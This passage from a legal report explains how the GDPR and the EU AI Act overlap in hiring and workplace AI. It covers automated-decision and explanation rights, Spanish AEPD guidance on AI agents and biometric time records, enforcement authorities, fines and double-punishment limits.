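- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. This is difficult to show if recruiters could read the applications themselves. But the EU data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines accept that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist.
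- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent. Job applicants can seldom refuse freely, so an employer should not count on this.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. If the tool uses special-category data, the employer also needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

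### Two rights to an explanation

People subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that two more years of experience would have put them on the shortlist.

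A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets altogether.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

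The two rights cover different cases:

- A recruiter studies the tool's ranking, reads all the files and rejects an applicant partly because of a low rank. Article 86 covers this decision. Article 22 does not, because a person made it.
- A bank's fraud-detection program closes a customer's account without human involvement. Article 22 covers this decision. Article 86 does not, because Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

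If both the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act could apply, the GDPR comes first, because Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already provide one. Article 86 is therefore most useful in the common case where a person decides with a machine's help. It does not give the applicant a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

### Proposals to change Article 22

Article 22 has not changed since the GDPR began to apply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would rewrite it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that the contract exception can apply even if a human could have made the decision. An employer could then automate its shortlisting much more easily.

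AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objects that this moves away from the current general ban, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar criticism. But by March 2026, a first compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

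The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should have its own in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Employers must therefore still follow the existing text.

Parts of the proposal other than Article 22 also matter to workers. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data-protection rights, according to a November 2026 report by Muna Turki on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

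### AI agents and the "rule of 2"

An employer could also give the work to an AI agent that reads applications, checks references, arranges interviews and sends rejections. Pehlivan's February 2026 post on the AEPD's guidance is about such agents, although it does not use hiring as its example. The AEPD thinks organisations should assess agents critically before adopting or rejecting them.

The controller remains responsible for what an agent does. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives the same account of the AEPD's guidance. It says the controller remains responsible because the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing, and autonomy does not make the agent a legal actor.

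Agents often call on outside services, and each call can export some data without the user or even the controller noticing. Pehlivan reports that the role of such a service depends on how the agent uses it:

- If the agent retrieves only non-personal data and the service cannot identify any user, the service falls outside data-protection law. A hiring agent might look up public holidays in this way.
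- If the service processes personal data to provide the agent's functions, it is typically a processor. An outside service that summarises CVs for the agent would be an example.
- If the agent consults a register that another organisation holds, one controller may be communicating with another. This could happen when the agent checks a degree with a university.

The AEPD expects controllers to map these flows and document the roles case by case. Controllers must also tell people if an agent introduces new recipients, storage periods, automated decisions or international transfers, and they often have to update their privacy notices and records.

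Agents usually have an operational memory, which keeps the context of a task, and a management memory, which logs their activity. Either can accumulate personal data that are excessive or out of date. The AEPD suggests separating memories, cleaning long-term memory automatically, creating "no log" zones and switching memory off for high-risk subtasks. From the outset, people must be able to exercise all their rights over personal data in memory, including access and erasure. The prompts users type can also be personal data. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD also warns against keeping data "just in case" and against letting one agent reuse data from one purpose for another.

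Article 22 of the GDPR applies to an agent, as to any other system, only if it makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It covers an agent that rejects applicants but not one that books interview rooms.

The AEPD borrows a "rule of 2" from cybersecurity to structure the risk analysis. Under this rule, the AEPD assesses whether an agent automatically processes information that nobody controls, has access to sensitive information, and acts automatically. It considers an agent that does all three without safeguards unacceptable. At least one constraint should always apply, such as human approval before the agent acts on uncontrolled information.

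The hiring agent would fail this test because applicants can write anything in a cover letter, the agent can open confidential files, and it sends rejections by itself. If a recruiter had to approve each rejection, the agent would meet the rule, and Article 22 would not apply as long as the recruiter really reviewed the decision. Replacing cover letters with a form of fixed options might also satisfy the rule, but the agent would still be rejecting people alone. The rule is therefore useful for checking security, but meeting it does not show that the agent complies with Article 22.

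These positions are the AEPD's. Pehlivan concludes that organisations should deploy agents "deliberately, not experimentally at the margins", which follows from the AEPD's concern about employees who build their own agents outside the organisation's controls. Pehlivan also thinks that well-designed agents can support stronger privacy than many traditional processes, and that badly governed ones can magnify existing weaknesses. The claim about stronger privacy rests mainly on traceability, since an agent's logs can show where data came from and how the agent used it. But Pehlivan warns in the post that traceability requires deliberate design, and gives no example there of an agent that has improved on an older process.

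The post covers only the GDPR, so it does not mention that a "no log" zone that suits the GDPR could remove records that the AI Act requires for a hiring agent. The employer would have to decide which events it must log and keep unnecessary personal data out of those entries.

### A use that the GDPR can bar

In December 2023, Pehlivan and Elena Valín wrote on Linklaters' blog about the AEPD's "new approach" to biometric records of working hours. Such records are a good test of whether the GDPR can prevent a use that the AI Act permits.

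The AI Act does not prohibit a terminal that checks an employee's face at the start and end of each shift. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so checking faces for this purpose does not by itself make the terminal high-risk.

The employer has much more to justify under the GDPR. Article 34.9 of Spain's Workers' Statute requires companies to record working hours, as Navalón Arnal explains in *Biometric data and time recording* (2025). That obligation can be a lawful basis for keeping the records. But the AEPD counts biometric data used to identify or authenticate people as special-category data, so the employer also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The AEPD found that Spanish law did not authorise such processing specifically enough, according to Pérez-Llorca's *Understanding the AEPD's Guide to Attendance Monitoring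 with Biometric Systems* (2023).

Consent does not solve the problem. The AEPD rejected it because of the imbalance between employer and employee, as IAPP's *AEPD releases guidance on biometric data usage* reports. Augusta Abogados, a Spanish law firm, also argues that consent could be free if employees had another way to clock in without risk to their rights, but that this alternative would show that the biometric system was unnecessary. This argument is disputable because the consent exception in Article 9 does not itself mention necessity. However, the GDPR's general rule on data minimisation does, and a card reader can usually record hours just as well.

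The AEPD has remained strict. ECIJA's *Data protection and the use of biometrics in the workplace* states that the authority accepts biometric processing at work only if the employer proves that no less intrusive alternative exists, completes an impact assessment with a favourable result and applies reinforced security. ECIJA also mentions recent penalties for fingerprint-based time records. In June 2026, Mondaq reported two more fines in biometric cases, one on FC Barcelona for using face and voice recognition without an impact assessment and one on another company for unlawful processing.

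The GDPR can therefore bar a use that the AI Act barely regulates. The same terminal could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another, because Article 9 of the GDPR lets national law or a collective agreement authorise the processing of sensitive data for employment purposes.

The pending GDPR reform could narrow the difference. The Commission proposed an exception for verifying identity when the person alone controls the biometric data or the means of verification. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position also provides for biometric verification with safeguards. An employee might then carry the face template on a personal card, but the employer would still have to show why the card alone was not enough.

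## Which authority enforces which law?

Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that ranks job applicants with an AI tool will answer to two authorities. A data-protection authority checks how the employer handles applicants' data, and a market surveillance authority checks whether the tool and its use comply with the AI Act.

Every member state has at least one independent data-protection authority. Under Article 58 GDPR, these authorities can demand information, order a controller to change or stop its processing, and impose fines. When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case, and the EDPB settles disputes between authorities.

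The AI Act borrows its enforcement structure from product safety law. Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system. Each state also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the "notified bodies" that assess some systems before they go on sale.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Data-protection authorities keep their powers over the personal data in such models.

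The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would have given the AI Office authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules on fines for operators of both platforms and models. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

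### What data-protection authorities gain under the AI Act

Member states may choose their data-protection authority as a market surveillance authority under Article 70. For high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires them to appoint either a data-protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The reason is that the state itself often uses these systems.

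The AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responsible for enforcing it in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS now calls itself the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority".

Article 77 helps authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data-protection authorities, to investigate high-risk systems listed in Annex III. For example, rejected job applicants might complain that an employer's ranking tool disadvantages one ethnic group. The GDPR lets the data-protection authority demand information from the employer, as controller, and from any processor, but the company that built the tool may be neither. Under Article 77, the authority can obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires for the tool. If this is not enough, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

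In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed routing these requests through the market surveillance authority, which would get the documents from the company if necessary. This would spare companies repeated requests for the same file, but a data-protection authority would then depend on how quickly another authority acted. According to Reed Smith, the EDPB and the EDPS supported the proposal's general aim in their joint opinion but feared that some of the simplifications could weaken protections for fundamental rights. Either way, Article 77 will be of limited use before December 2027, because most providers do not have to draw up the documentation until then.

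Data-protection authorities also receive a notification each time the police use real-time facial recognition in public under one of the Act's exceptions. The Catalan authority, APDCAT, puts this task first in its study of what the Act requires of such authorities.

### Spain's two agencies

Spain created a separate AI agency before the AI Act was adopted. Pehlivan and Elena Valín reported in a September 2023 post for Linklaters that the government had approved the creation of AESIA on 22 August and expected it to start work within three months. The agency would run test environments, issue guidelines on the future Act and oversee voluntary quality seals. They called its creation "a significant step" in Spain's efforts to shape AI governance in the EU, but did not discuss the AEPD or how the agencies would divide their work.

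They mentioned that AESIA would come under the Ministry of Economic Affairs. This later mattered because an agency attached to a ministry can hardly meet the independence conditions in Article 74(8).

On 15 July 2025, when Spain still had no law naming its AI Act authorities, the AEPD said that it could already act against AI systems that infringe data-protection rights, including systems that the AI Act prohibits (CADE, *Spanish Data Protection Agency clarifies its role in enforcing EU's AI act*). MLex's headline, *Spain's data protection authority ready to enforce AI Act's bans* (2025), is broader than the AEPD's own claim, which its newsletter limited to processing that affects the right to data protection (AEPD, 2025). The AEPD was therefore relying on its GDPR powers. It could stop an employer from analysing employees' emotions with AI because the processing was unlawful under the GDPR,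 but it could not fine the employer for breaching the AI Act's ban.

On 26 May 2026, the government approved a bill to settle the division of powers (summarised in Colomina and Sanchez-Ros, Linklaters, 2026). Its preamble gives AESIA every area not assigned to another authority (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). Financial supervisors would keep responsibility for their sectors (Osborne Clarke, *Spain makes progress on AI regulation*, 2026). For some typical systems, the result would have been as follows.

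| System | Supervisor under the AI Act (Spanish bill) | Supervisor under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool of a private employer | AESIA | AEPD |
| Credit scoring by a bank | Bank of Spain | AEPD |
| Border control | AEPD | AEPD |
| Biometric identification and categorisation | AEPD | AEPD |
| AI that helps judges | General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | CGPJ, for the courts' judicial work |

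The AEPD (2026) had raised several objections to an earlier draft in its legal report. It rejected the government's assumption that the law would cost nothing, because Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires states to give their authorities adequate staff and money. The AEPD had already estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, and in the report it added €450,000 for further tasks in the draft.

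The AEPD was also worried about its independence. When police or immigration authorities plan to use certain biometric systems, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority the notified body that assesses them. The notifying authority, a directorate within a ministry, would thus have supervised the AEPD. The draft also allowed the notifying authority to impose penalties, and the published bill kept that power.

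The AEPD had also questioned whether it should supervise AI used in criminal investigations, since the judiciary and the public prosecutor already oversee part of that field. The government seems to have listened, because La Moncloa's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), assign the supervision of AI in law enforcement to the CGPJ.

The bill never became law. The government dissolved parliament in October 2026 and called an election for 29 November. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) explains that all pending bills lapsed and that the new parliament can debate them only if someone reintroduces them. *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) confirms that the AI bill was among them.

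The AI Act's bans apply in Spain, but Spain still lacks the planned national law setting penalties for breaching them. The AEPD's GDPR powers therefore remain the most reliable means of enforcement against prohibited systems that process personal data, as they were in July 2025.

### Which fines are higher?

The AI Act's highest fines exceed the GDPR's, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, but they apply only to prohibited practices. For most other breaches, the GDPR's upper limit is higher. In the table, the maximum is the larger of the two amounts, and the percentage refers to worldwide annual turnover.

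| Law | Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| GDPR | Principles, lawful basis, people's rights | €20 million or 4% |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems, transparency and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR | Other duties, such as security and impact assessments | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act | Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

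A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for a prohibited AI system. If it used a high-risk hiring tool, it could be fined up to €30 million for breaching its duties as a deployer and up to €40 million for processing applicants' data without a lawful basis. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the limit at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower.

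The Spanish bill would have adopted the 7% limit and added a category of minor breaches. Linklaters gives the maximum fine for these as €500,000 or 1% of turnover, but DLA Piper gives it as €500,000 or 0.5%. Public bodies would have faced only warnings and disciplinary measures, according to Osborne Clarke.

### Can both authorities punish the same act?

Two authorities may want to fine a call centre for using AI to infer its employees' emotions from their voices. The AI Act prohibits this at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the employer probably has no lawful basis for it under the GDPR either.

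Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. It can cover administrative fines if they are punitive and severe enough, as the highest fines under the AI Act and the GDPR probably are.

In March 2022, the Court of Justice explained in *bpost* (C-117/20) how this works for two different laws. The Belgian postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discount system, but a court annulled the decision because it found no discrimination. Meanwhile, the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million over the same discounts, for abusing its dominant position. bpost argued that the second case was no longer allowed.

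The Court first asks whether there is already a final decision and whether both cases concern the same facts. Only the facts count here, so it makes no difference that the two laws protect different interests. If the answer to both questions is yes, the second case is allowed only under strict conditions:

- The law provides for both sets of proceedings, and they pursue different legitimate aims that complement each other.
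- Clear and precise rules let companies predict which conduct may lead to two cases, and provide for coordination between the authorities.
- The authorities coordinated sufficiently and acted within a short time of each other.
- The penalties together are proportionate to the seriousness of the conduct.

The call centre could argue that the first condition is not met. Postal regulation and competition law have clearly different aims, whereas the ban on emotion recognition at work and the GDPR both protect employees' private lives. However, the AI Act bans a type of system from workplaces, while the GDPR controls what an employer does with data. The Court would probably accept that difference, but it has not yet ruled on these two laws together.

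Article 99(7) of the AI Act helps with proportionality because it requires an authority setting a fine to consider any earlier fine that another authority imposed for the same activity under a different law. Coordination between authorities may be harder to prove. The Spanish bill would have created a joint committee of market surveillance authorities, chaired by AESIA, but the bill lapsed.

Many cases will not raise the problem. If a provider scrapes personal data unlawfully and later fails to write the technical documentation, it has committed two separate acts. Article 50 also does not prevent one authority from fining the provider of a tool and another from fining the employer that uses it, because they are different companies.

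### One authority or two?

In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that member states choose data-protection authorities for the areas in Article 74(8) and consider them for other high-risk systems that affect personal data. It cited the authorities' independence and experience with AI and fundamental rights.

Data protection authorities do have experience. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviewed its work on AI from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers matters such as legal bases, children and automated decisions. Pehlivan's posts for Linklaters reported that the AEPD issued 40% of all GDPR fines in the European Economic Area in 2022 and 367 fines in 2023.

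The Spanish government preferred a separate agency alongside specialised authorities. It argued in the bill's preamble that AI systems are too varied and complex for a single supervisor, and that the AI Act punishes breaches of market rules rather than every unlawful use of AI. AESIA also has tasks that would suit a data-protection authority poorly. La Moncloa (2024), the prime minister's office, lists promoting standards, assessing AI models and acting as a "think & do tank". Anyone who agrees with Judith Arnal that data-protection authorities already hold back AI in Europe also has a reason not to give them more power.

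Michael Will, who heads the Bavarian authority, says in Simmons & Simmons' *The GDPR and AI Act* (2025) that the GDPR mostly binds those who use technology, and that the AI Act fills a gap by regulating the technology itself. Companies can build on their GDPR work in six areas, including risk assessment, documentation and human oversight.

Will's observation supports both sides. Data-protection authorities know the records that companies will reuse, but they have less experience of testing products. They would add little to supervising a system that finds cracks in turbine blades. The case for them is strong for tools that rank applicants or score borrowers, because most of the likely harm comes from how these tools treat people and their data. The Spanish bill assigned these tools to AESIA and the financial supervisors, which left two authorities in charge where the laws overlap most. That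 can work, but only if the authorities cooperate closely, and Osborne Clarke noted that the details of the joint committee were still undecided.

A data-protection authority would also need the funding. The AEPD's objections to the draft show that even an experienced authority may not want new powers without the staff to use them.

### The joint guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission are writing guidelines on how the two laws fit together, but no draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. The EDPB called for clarification in December 2024. In November 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, an EU official promised a draft "in the coming months" and said it would not wait for changes to the laws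 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*).

Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at a conference in Dublin in mid-2026 that the guidelines should be general but practical, with concrete examples. Roccia (2026) reports in *A view from Brussels* that the guidelines could let organisations cover the data protection impact assessment and the fundamental rights impact assessment in one document.

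The session slides, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, also list transparency, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and AI decision-making. They do not list enforcement, although the EDPB had asked for clarity on that too in 2024. Companies may therefore have to wait longer to learn how two authorities should handle the same case.

The closest model is the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), in which the board applies the GDPR together with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. For example, the DSA bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, even if the platform has a lawful basis and an exception under the GDPR. The board also accepts that the DSA's duty to protect minors can be a lawful basis for processing, as long as the processing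 is necessary and proportionate.

Those guidelines took a year to go from consultation draft to final version. At the same pace, a draft on the AI Act published in early 2027 would become final in early 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring start to apply.
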